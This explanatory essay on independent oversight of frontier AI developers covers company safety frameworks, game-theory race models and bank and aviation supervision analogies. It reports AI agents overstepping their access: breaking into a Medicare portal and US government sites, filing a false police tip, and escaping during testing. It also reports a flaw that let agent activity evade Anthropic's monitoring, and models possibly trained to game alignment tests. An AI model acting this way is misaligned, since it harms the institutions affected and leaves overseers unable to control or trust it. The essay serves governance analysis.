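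At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can override its advice, though the board can reverse the decision. An arrangement like this protects better against a careless team than against an ambitious leader.

The people who start a dangerous project may also lose any say in how others use it. Leo Szilard helped persuade President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously. In 1945 he organised a petition asking President Truman to offer Japan public terms of surrender before using the bomb. Saunders notes that the petition never reached Truman, and that the general in charge of the project responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law. A developer's good intentions may likewise have little effect once a government or a new chief executive takes over.

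This argument is stronger the more likely a decisive advantage is. Three American companies are close together at the front, which makes it harder for any of them to dominate the rest, though AI that speeds up AI research could widen a small lead. A government overseer might also seize the technology for itself, but that danger is smaller if the overseer can only stop a system, not direct it. In either case, oversight has to be in place before the system exists, because a developer that no longer has to obey anyone has little reason to accept it.

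### Who gets a say

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. In the institute's poll of 2,000 American adults, about 64% said that developers should either wait until superhuman AI is shown to be safe and controllable or never build it. Only 5% favoured the current course of fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns on the issue, and the wording of such questions affects the answers, but wording alone would not easily explain such a lopsided result.

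Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who could carry out a project that would affect millions of people. Two favour it, but almost everyone else thinks it would do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote should perhaps include everyone affected. A handful of AI companies are in much the same position as those three agents.

This leaves open who should speak for the public. Karpf wants the state to do it. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the commission could already hold AI companies liable far more aggressively for the harm their products cause. A government has legal authority and usually some claim to represent its citizens, but superintelligence would also affect people who cannot vote in American elections.

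In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, instead propose a citizens' assembly that would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Citizens' assemblies usually consist of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear from experts and deliberate before reaching a view. Landemore and Tang support letting outside evaluators into the companies, but argue that evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

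Such an assembly would have no power of its own, and it could hardly examine a new model in the weeks before its release. It would be better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable for which benefits, a question on which technical staff have no special expertise.

A legitimate overseer might not make better decisions than the developer. The public might block a safe system out of fear, or approve a dangerous one because it promised cheap medicine. But the public's right to a say doesn't depend on deciding better. A surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient does, but still needs the patient's consent. The comparison is imperfect, because billions of people cannot each have a veto over a technology, and any collective decision will go against some of them. Even so, it gives the developer a reason to seek permission even when it is confident that it is right.

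### What happened to the companies' own limits

All three leading developers have safety policies that let them adjust their commitments in response to what their rivals do. This weakens the reply that developers already bind themselves through these policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most explicit exception. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that a reckless release would raise the risk to everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism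 when it appeared.

These are meaningful conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a careless rival weakens its own, as long as OpenAI's remain stronger.

If a model reaches the "Critical" level, which includes being able to improve itself without human help, the same document requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It had good reason to, since nobody yet knew what adequate safeguards would look like, but this makes the promise to halt less firm. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

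Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider a rival's weak safeguards when deciding whether a model that people could misuse is safe enough to release. The company reasons that its own release adds little risk if a similar model is already public with few protections. It may also accept weaker security because it thinks some protections do little for society unless the whole field adopts them. The April 2026 revision also tightened the policy by adding lower thresholds so that some precautions begin earlier. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the revision an improvement overall but found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

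Anthropic made the largest change. In its earlier policies, it promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

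Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only in certain circumstances. One is that it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. Another is that it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a similar argument for theirs, in which case it will match their safeguards. The first is unlikely with OpenAI and Google close behind, and the second fails if even one relevant competitor is careless. Anthropic says it may pause in other cases and would strongly consider it, but the decision would be its own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic says it cannot make.

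Anthropic has loosened its rules in some revisions, but in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The company also publishes its lapses. In 2024 it found that it had completed one round of safety evaluations three days after a three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the deadline to six months, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

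That may well have been a sensible change, and a policy nobody could revise would still reflect what people understood in 2023. But an aircraft manufacturer that finds a safety rule impractical has to persuade a regulator to relax it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a member of staff propose changes to the company's policy, and its board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations would probably be for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

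### How long the 2026 incidents took to come out

A company's judgment also depends on knowing what its systems are doing. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. OpenAI took roughly two months to detect the breach and up to six more weeks to report it. Days after notifying the government, it published a list of incidents alongside its new protocol for reporting them, and left this one out. It has since apologised.

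OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-year. The company did not notice the intrusions until researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered them. OpenAI confirmed them in late September and admitted to a further intrusion on 20 September, weeks after it announced new safeguards.

Anthropic had similar problems. In October 2026 it reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to The Business Times. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

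Companies in many industries take months to discover a security breach, so slow detection alone is not a sign of bad faith. But it means a developer can sincerely believe its systems are under control when they are not. Transluce's discovery shows that outsiders can sometimes see what a developer has missed, even without access to its internal records.

The companies disclosed much of this voluntarily, which makes them more trustworthy than if they had said nothing. But the Medicare case shows the limits of voluntary disclosure, because nobody reading OpenAI's list of its own failures could have known that an incident was missing.

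### Inside knowledge and good character

The people who build a model usually know more about it than anyone else. They have seen failed experiments and odd results that are never published, and an overseer without that knowledge could easily worry about the wrong thing. This is a strong argument for giving overseers more access and listening to a developer's staff, but a weaker one for letting the company decide, because management can override the employees who have this knowledge, as OpenAI's did with those who warned about poor monitoring.

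Expertise can also mislead people about unfamiliar risks. Armstrong describes scientists who altered flu viruses in ways that could have caused a disaster if the viruses had escaped. When critics challenged the scientists, they tended to rely on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. These methods work well enough for ordinary research, but there was no reason to think they were designed to handle small chances of enormous harm.

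A developer's character also matters. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A company trying to go public has a lot to lose from such a decision, and one that cared only about winning would probably not have made it, so the pause is better evidence of restraint than any policy document.

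But a pause on general release doesn't necessarily stop a company from training stronger models or using them internally to speed up its research. The people who began this pause can also end it whenever they like. Good character also does little to prevent honest mistakes. The six developers in the first example all wanted what was best for the world, and there was still a 47% chance that one of them would go ahead.

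## How incentives differ for a leader and a follower

A developer that judges the risks correctly may still take too many, because its gain from caution depends on what its rivals do. In game theory, the mathematics of such choices, an outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, when no player could do better by changing only its own choice. A stable outcome can still be bad for everybody. Two developers may both want a race to end but keep racing because each expects to lose if it slows down first.

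### Safety as a cost in speed

Many models of AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A weaker team can therefore overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

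Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but as e rises to 1, a rival's safe success becomes as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that every team knows how capable the others are. The leader's safety then depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can win only by setting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning then gives the follower an expected payoff of almost s − Δ at best, while losing gives it s × (1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.4 and full hostility (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the hostility raises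 its safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. A leader whose lead is at least as large as e takes every precaution.

The follower never wins in this version of the model, but the closer it is to the leader, the more dangerous the leader's AI will be. This supports Alexander's hope that a careful company could use a long lead for safety work. It also suggests that a company with a lead of less than a month, as CA23 predicts for Anthropic, would have time for very little of that work.

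Now suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and that all capabilities between 0 and μ are equally likely. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen 1/n of the time with n teams. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or the team chooses complete safety if this is above 1. More teams therefore mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win without lowering its safety and so has less to lose by lowering it.

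In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risk. The table shows the chance of disaster in all three cases when μ is 2, which means the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by abandoning all precautions.

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
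|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full hostility | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half hostility | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full hostility | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more information usually raise the risk in this model. But when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can make the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. For example, with hostility at half its maximum and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. When capability matters little and hostility is low, the race can also be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

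The finding about information matters for oversight because an overseer has to inspect every developer, and anything it publishes shows rivals how close they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached a less worrying result by adding luck, so that the strongest player doesn't always win. In their model, publishing everyone's capabilities leads players who discover that they are far apart to compete less, and players who discover that they are close to cut safety drastically. Overall, public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. AI research probably involves enough luck to make this model the better guide, though an overseer would still have some reason to keep what it learns about a close race confidential.

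### Pausing or racing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this assumption. Their players are two states, a leader and a follower, and each either pauses or races. Four quantities determine what they do:

- Δ is the capability gap between them.
- W is the winner's advantage. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1.
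- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to both players. It can be greater than 1.
- σ is the uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less a lead tells anyone about who will win.

In the paper's model, a player that pauses has no chance of causing a disaster, while a player that races and wins has a 15% chance, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing doesn't take a player out of the contest, because one of the two wins even if both pause. Pausing is therefore more like slow, careful development than a halt, which makes the model a reasonable match for the oversight condition.

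If both players make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A player that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = 0.15/σ. If σ is 0.1, a follower with a 20% chance of winning would raise it to about 53% by racing while the leader pauses.

Comparing the expected payoffs shows how bad a disaster must be before a player prefers to pause. If the other player is pausing, the condition is:

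C > (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1

If the other player is racing, it is:

C > (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1

L is the player's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and it is the only term that differs between the leader and the follower. The follower has a higher L, so a disaster has to be worse before it will pause. It risks less by racing than the leader does, because it probably wouldn't have won anyway.

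These conditions produce four situations.

| Situation | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| Preemption | Both race |

In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ at 0.1, evenly matched players both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust situation, and above that both pause. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, both race until C reaches about 2.9. Between about 2.9 and 3.1, the leader pauses while the follower races, and above that both pause.

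A clear lead can therefore either support or undermine a mutual pause. If C is 2, evenly matched players could keep to a pause, but a follower that is well behind would break it. If C is 5, evenly matched players might race out of mistrust, while unequal players would both pause. Lowering the winner's advantage makes pausing more attractive to both players. So does raising the uncertainty, because racing then improves a player's chances less.

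None of the four situations has to be a prisoner's dilemma, though Preemption can be one. People often describe the AI race as this game, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler model, in which a mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. In that model, a mutual pause is stable if the chance of disaster is greater than 1/(1 + k), where k is the harm of a disaster divided by the benefit of winning. If k is 9, the risk has to be above 10%. At a 15% risk, k has to be above about 5.7. A mutual pause is harder to keep in this model because a player that breaks it becomes the only one building.

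### What oversight changes

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much an overseer's power to stop a developer matters. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1 to both developers. As in Roussel and colleagues' model, a developer that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster.

| Leader | Follower | Chance the leader wins | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Chance of disaster |
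|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Races | Pauses | 90% | 0.63 | −0.04 | 13.5% |
| Pauses | Races | 60% | 0.54 | 0.28 | 6% |
| Races | Races | 80% | 0.53 | 0.02 | 15% |

In the third row, the leader has a 60% chance of a safe win, which adds 0.60 to its payoff. It also has a 6% chance of a disaster that the follower causes (40% × 15%), which lowers its payoff to 0.54. The follower wins 40% of the time, and each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 on average, so its payoff is 0.28.

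The leader does better by pausing than by racing, no matter what the follower does, though only barely if the follower races (0.54 for pausing against 0.53 for racing). The follower does better by racing, no matter what the leader does. The only stable outcome is therefore Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races. It carries a 6% chance of disaster, all of it from the follower.

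Now suppose that an overseer can advise the developers and improve their safety practices but cannot stop them, and that its help cuts the risk that racing causes a disaster from 15% to 5%. Racing is now safe enough that the leader races too, so the total risk of disaster falls only from 6% to 5%. It would have fallen to 2% if the leader had still chosen not to race. An overseer that could forbid racing would reduce it to zero.

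| Oversight | What happens | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The leader pauses, the follower races | 0.54 | 0.28 | 6% |
| Makes racing safer | Both race | 0.71 | 0.14 | 5% |
| Can forbid racing | Both pause | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0% |

A smaller improvement in safety would have increased the total risk. If the overseer had cut the risk of racing only from 15% to 14%, the leader would have started racing and the total risk would have jumped from 6% to 14%. The advice reduces the total risk only if it brings the risk of racing below 6%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a similar effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states. In their model, players who are not yet using the riskiest technologies may respond to safety improvements by taking more risks. Economists call this risk compensation.

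This is why an overseer's access and expert advice may achieve little without the power to stop the developers. Safety research is still useful. If both developers are going to race anyway, every reduction in risk helps, and an overseer with that power could use the research to decide when it is safe to go ahead.

The follower has the most reason to resist a binding rule. Without oversight it gets 0.28, and a ban on racing would reduce this to 0.20 while raising the leader from 0.54 to 0.80. However, the follower loses from the ban only because the leader was already holding back. Once racing becomes safer and both developers race, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a ban would raise the follower from 0.14 to 0.20 and the leader from 0.71 to 0.80.

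This may help explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies are behind the leader, welcomed Amodei's call for pacing. If they believe no company will quit the race on its own, a rule that binds everyone could serve their interests as well as Anthropic's. They might still resist the rule when it was about to stop one of their own models.

In the original case the leader already pauses, so a rule would have to cover the follower to have any effect, and covering the follower alone would remove all the risk. Policymakers who exempt smaller or slower developers to protect competition could therefore be exempting the developer most likely to cause a disaster, if it is close enough to win.

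Followers can fairly complain that a ban on racing protects whoever is ahead when it begins. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly shield incumbent companies and their profits. In the example, a follower that pauses still has a 20% chance of winning, but it loses its best way to raise that chance. This is a real loss, but the extra chance came from endangering other people, and the follower has no obvious right to it.

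The leader could also compensate the follower, since the leader gains 0.26 from the ban and the follower loses only 0.08. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries if the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. In the example, a safe loss is worth nothing to the follower. If it were worth more than 0.4, the follower would pause voluntarily. Agreements to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore partly substitute for an overseer.

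### How sensitive the result is

Changing one number at a time can change what both developers do.

| Change to the example without oversight | What happens | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | The leader pauses, the follower races | 6% |
| A disaster costs each developer 0.5 instead of 1 | Both race | 15% |
| A disaster costs each developer 3 | Both pause | 0% |
| A follower racing alone wins 41% of the time instead of 40% | Both race | 15% |
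| A safe loss is worth 0.5 | Both pause | 0% |

The leader pauses against a racing follower if the harm from a disaster exceeds about 0.89. The follower pauses only if the harm exceeds 2.33, even when the leader is already pausing. The exact thresholds mean little, but in Roussel and colleagues' formulas, too, the player more likely to lose always has the higher threshold.

Only the loss that the developer itself expects to bear matters here. A bankrupt company cannot pay for all the harm it has caused, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A developer's executives would die in a disaster that killed everyone, but they might think one unlikely or give more weight to the prize. The table leaves out people outside the companies, although they would suffer most of the harm. Even if racing is the best choice for both developers, it may be terrible for the public, and this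 would be a reason for oversight even if neither company had made a mistake.

### Companies instead of states

Roussel and colleagues model states, and not all of their model applies to companies. Like states, companies would all suffer in a disaster, and a company that is behind has less to lose by taking risks. But a government can order the companies in its own country to stop, whereas no authority can order two great powers to. The last row of the oversight table is therefore more realistic for Anthropic and OpenAI than for the United States and China. Losing may also harm a company less than it would a state. A company that comes second could still sell useful products, though one that has borrowed heavily to buy computing power might not survive.

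The race also involves more than two companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the chance of disaster. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. A disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win, as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

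That would explain how an executive can sincerely fear a technology while spending billions to build it. It also complicates proposals to slow everyone down by restricting computing power. Extra resources can reduce the risk in a market with few firms, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but they increase it in a crowded market. Three companies now share the lead, and the model alone isn't enough to tell which kind of market they are in, because that depends on how large the prize and the danger are.

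One cautious company can achieve more in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model than in the worked example. If it can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less need to hurry. In the worked example, the follower races whatever the leader does. One difference is that firms in the model can adjust their speed gradually, while the follower in the example must either race at full speed or pause. Real companies can also adjust gradually, so the example probably exaggerates how unwilling followers are to slow down.

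*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience for profits, the harm that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. A monopolist would have no rivals but would still have the first two reasons to go too fast.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat the race as a single decision, but developers can watch one another and change course. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that adjust their speeds continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and the danger grows with the gap. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can settle into developing only as fast as safety research allows. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

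The follower may still race on the way to the safer outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader slows down or stops, the follower races until it catches up, and then both hold back. The leader gives up its lead because it expects the follower to stop racing once they are level. In one of their examples, if the follower would never stop, slowing down is worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing at once. The follower's current speed is therefore weak evidence of whether the leader's pause has failed. The outcome depends on what the follower does after catching up, so the leader needs some way to trust that it will stop racing.

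Their model also shows that different kinds of safety progress affect incentives differently. Lowering the chance that a racing firm causes a disaster encourages racing, as in the worked example. But faster safety research makes it easier for firms to hold back, because it reduces the advantage of racing over developing at a safe pace.

Transparency also helps here, although Armstrong and colleagues usually found the opposite. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can break an agreement and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the rival's delay in responding. The two results are compatible because knowing that a rival is close makes a single reckless sprint more tempting, while transparency makes a long secret sprint harder to conceal.

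How much time a lead gives the leader also depends on how the follower makes progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that a follower closes the gap faster if it relies little on knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader pauses, a follower that mostly copies it will soon run short of things to copy, but one with strong research of its own can keep going. The example doesn't account for this difference because it uses a single figure, 40%, for any follower that races alone.

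The players in these models are also perfectly rational, unlike real people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied 338 people playing a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away, but raised their own risk of a setback. The highest possible risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, or that those more willing to take risks would make more unsafe choices.

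In exploratory analysis, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and falling behind tended to have the same effect. The evidence about falling behind is weak. The effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not another, and it applied mainly when both players had just played safely. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test how people treat a disaster that everyone would share. At most, it suggests that followers take risks partly in reaction to their rivals, and that telling them how dangerous racing is may not be enough to stop them.

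Finally, the players in the worked example know the odds. The leader pauses because 0.54 is more than 0.53, a comparison that no real developer could make. A real developer would have to guess its chance of winning, its rival's chance and the danger of racing, and a small error in any of these guesses could reverse its decision. If racing carried a 15% risk but the leader thought it was 14%, the leader would race. The follower would race at either figure, so the chance of disaster would be 15%.

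## What makes oversight independent and binding

In the example of a leader and a follower, an overseer that could only give advice left a 5% chance of disaster, and one that could forbid racing removed it. That assumed the overseer knew what both developers were doing and was willing to stop them. Real overseers have failed on both counts, often because of the terms on which they worked. Six questions about those terms test whether oversight is independent and binding:

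1. Who appoints the overseers, and who can remove them?
2. Who pays them?
3. What may they see, and does this include unreleased models and the developer's own use of AI?
4. May they publish what they find?
5. Can they stop training or use?
6. Can the developer end or amend the arrangement?

A developer that picks its overseers can pick people who already share its assumptions, so it never needs to pressure them. If it can also remove them, they have a reason to be lenient. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one company has a similar reason, because it can hardly afford to lose that company, even if nobody mentions it.

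Overseers with too little access may confidently approve the wrong thing. An overseer who examined only finished products would have missed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during internal testing. Such an overseer might never see a model that a company uses only for its own research.

If overseers cannot publish, outsiders cannot tell whether they found no problems or had their findings suppressed. This matters less when the overseers can stop the work. Overseers who can do neither are only consultants, because the developer decides what to do with their advice. The power to stop work also has to cover training and internal use, not just sales.

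A developer that can end or amend the oversight arrangement can undo all its other protections. It will be most tempted to do so when the overseers are about to find or forbid something important, so years of cooperation in easy cases are weak evidence that it will cooperate in a hard one.

### Examiners inside banks

Amodei compares the evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with assets above $500 billion. The government employs these examiners, and the law gives them access to all of a bank's affairs. Their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and can remove its executives. Certain senior examiners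 must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

Banks fund their supervision through compulsory fees, so industry money is compatible with independence as long as no bank can withhold it after an unwelcome finding. Letting banks choose their regulator undermines that independence. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched in 2007 to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks. That office got 12% to 15% of its fee income from Washington Mutual. A Senate investigation found that the office's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual in five years without forcing the bank to fix them. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

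Strong powers do not help if overseers don't use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had seen many of the problems and moved too slowly. Depositors did not know about the warnings, because bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential. Supervisors have a good reason for this secrecy, since news of trouble can start a bank run, but the public then has to trust them to act.

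### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before anyone can sell it in the United States. The agency has never had enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturers' employees. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were acting on the FAA's behalf. Boeing chose and paid them, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

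The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without action by the pilots. Boeing first limited the software to moving part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to low-speed flight. Key FAA certification engineers told the transport department's inspector general that they had not known about the change. MCAS also relied on a single sensor. False readings from that sensor set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

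A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing's representatives had in several cases failed to pass important information to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Divided loyalty was only part of the problem. Boeing also misjudged how quickly pilots would recognise the fault, and an independent engineer could have made the same mistake.

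The FAA never gave up its power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem was not fixed, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution. It grounded them only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and many others had already done so, and kept them grounded for 20 months. Congress kept the delegation system but required the FAA to approve each company appointee and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with the appointees' work.

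### What carries over to AI

Aviation's lessons about appointments, pay and nerve apply fairly directly to AI because they concern people, but its testing methods don't. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers have decades of data to check this against. A conventional analysis of what happens when one sensor fails could have exposed the danger in MCAS.

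Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but Cotra warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game those tests.

A test for dangerous models can stop being informative if developers train their models to pass it. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 70% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. It flags 7 dangerous models and 18 safe ones. Of the 75 that pass, 3 are dangerous, so a model that passes has a 4% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the test. Now suppose developers train their models to pass, and the test flags only 20% of the dangerous ones. Then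 8 of the 80 models that pass are dangerous, so a model that passes is as likely to be dangerous as one that was never tested.

An overseer of AI therefore needs to see how a developer trained a model and to run tests the developer has not seen in advance. In the example, 18 of the 25 flagged models are safe even before anyone games the test, so a power to halt work while evaluators investigate is easier to defend on this kind of evidence than a power to ban a model permanently.

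AI companies also change faster than banks. They regularly give their internal agents new tools and permissions and alter the systems that monitor them, so a review can be out of date within weeks. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence for this reason.

The FAA delegated to Boeing because Boeing had the staff and the expertise, and overseers of AI will be tempted to delegate to developers for the same reason. They may also delegate to AI. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they had so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

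### Evaluators inside Anthropic

METR first worked inside a developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity and greatly reduced the chance that anyone would monitor it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day. Testing a finished model would not have uncovered either problem.

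In September, Amodei went much further, promising an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models.

Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), although Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication altogether. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation,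 and the consultancy Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

The ban on vetoes is an improvement. Under older terms, METR staff reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked that review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, but readers of a review written under such terms cannot know how many other reviews a company has suppressed.

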